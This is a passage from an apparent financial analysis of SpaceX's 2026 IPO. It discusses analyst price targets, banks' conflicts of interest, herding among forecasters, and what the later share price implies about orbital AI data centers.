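Granda advises investors to add about two years to any date SpaceX gives, which would move the first large launches of AI satellites from 2028 to 2030. But SpaceX can meet its dates. It had promised that Starship would start delivering payloads in the second half of 2026. Granda expected that to happen in 2027 or 2028, but Starship released Starlink satellites in orbit in September 2026.

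SpaceX's record gives reason to think it can build an AI satellite, but less reason to think it can launch thousands of them cheaply, because it has missed its targets most often on flight rates and Starship.

### The price targets of July 2026

Analysts at banks that sell an IPO have to wait before publishing opinions on the shares. For SpaceX this quiet period lasted 25 days, and most of the banks published on July 7. According to Tully (2026), 18 of the 23 banks gave an opinion, and all 18 were favorable.

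The median analyst price target was $225 a share, which would value SpaceX at about $3 trillion. Stifel's was the lowest, at $190. Raymond James's was the highest, at $800, but it was for 2031, while the others were for 12 to 18 months ahead. Of the two lead banks, Goldman Sachs set a target of $205 and Morgan Stanley set one of $300, as Cabili (2026) reported in *Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley split on SpaceX stock by $1 trillion*. Other counts gave averages of $236, in The Star's *SpaceX hailed as the next industrial platform* (2026), and $247, in Axios' *Why Wall Street is bullish on SpaceX* (2026).

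Some descriptions of SpaceX were extravagant. Deutsche Bank called it "the apex of civilizational ambition", according to The Daily Upside, and the shares fell almost 7% the same day.

Jay Ritter, who keeps the standard IPO records, told Tully that the analysts seemed to be copying one another. He thought they took the current price, added a large percentage and avoided standing out. He also doubted that a company of SpaceX's size could add $1 trillion in value so soon.

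The analysts' targets support him. Fourteen of the 17 fell between $200 and $250, a narrow range for a company whose value varies almost fourfold across Morningstar's scenarios. Analysts who read the same prospectus would reach somewhat similar targets on their own, but probably not ones this close together.

The banks also had a conflict of interest. They had just shared $500 million in fees, and SpaceX was likely to need them again for bonds and further share sales. Prof G Media, Scott Galloway's company, compared the targets to the research that led to a 2003 legal settlement. That settlement required banks to separate their analysts from the bankers who win deals and to stop linking the two groups' pay.

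Kearing (2026) reports in *SpaceX (NASDAQ:SPCX) Stock Has Consensus Price Target of $221.44 According to Brokerages* that 46 firms covered SpaceX by October, with an average target of $221. Nine rated the shares "hold" and five "sell". If the 18 banks from July, which had sold the shares, were all still positive, those 14 ratings came from the other 28 firms, so half of the firms that hadn't sold the shares were unconvinced. But the other half recommended SpaceX without having earned fees from the IPO, so the conflict of interest doesn't explain all of the optimism.

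### What the later share price can tell us

SpaceX shares traded at about $142 on November 9, 5% above the IPO price, according to *SpaceX (NASDAQ:SPCX) Stock Price Up 5.8%* (Byerly, 2026). The buyers looked right by the autumn, although the share price had seemed to support the sceptics in the summer.

In the worked example above, the August low of around $105 implies a 50% chance of the Moonshot, and $142 implies 88%. The June peak of $211 is higher than the share value in the Moonshot, so no probability could explain it. Starship's first trip to orbit and the third-quarter profit may justify some of the autumn recovery, but the outlook for orbital computing can't have changed that much in five months. The growing supply of shares also affected the price.

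Pessimists' views may also have had too little effect on the price. People who thought SpaceX was overvalued mostly avoided the shares instead of betting against them, so people who liked the company set the price.

The banks' targets run until at least July 2027, so they haven't failed yet. Morningstar's estimate will take longer to judge, because the firm doesn't expect to know before 2028 whether Starship and orbital data centers work. Even then, one result can't show whether the right probability in June 2026 was 7% or 80%.

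Buyers at $135 could also make money without the Starmind satellites if Starlink keeps growing and AI companies keep renting computers in Memphis at today's prices.
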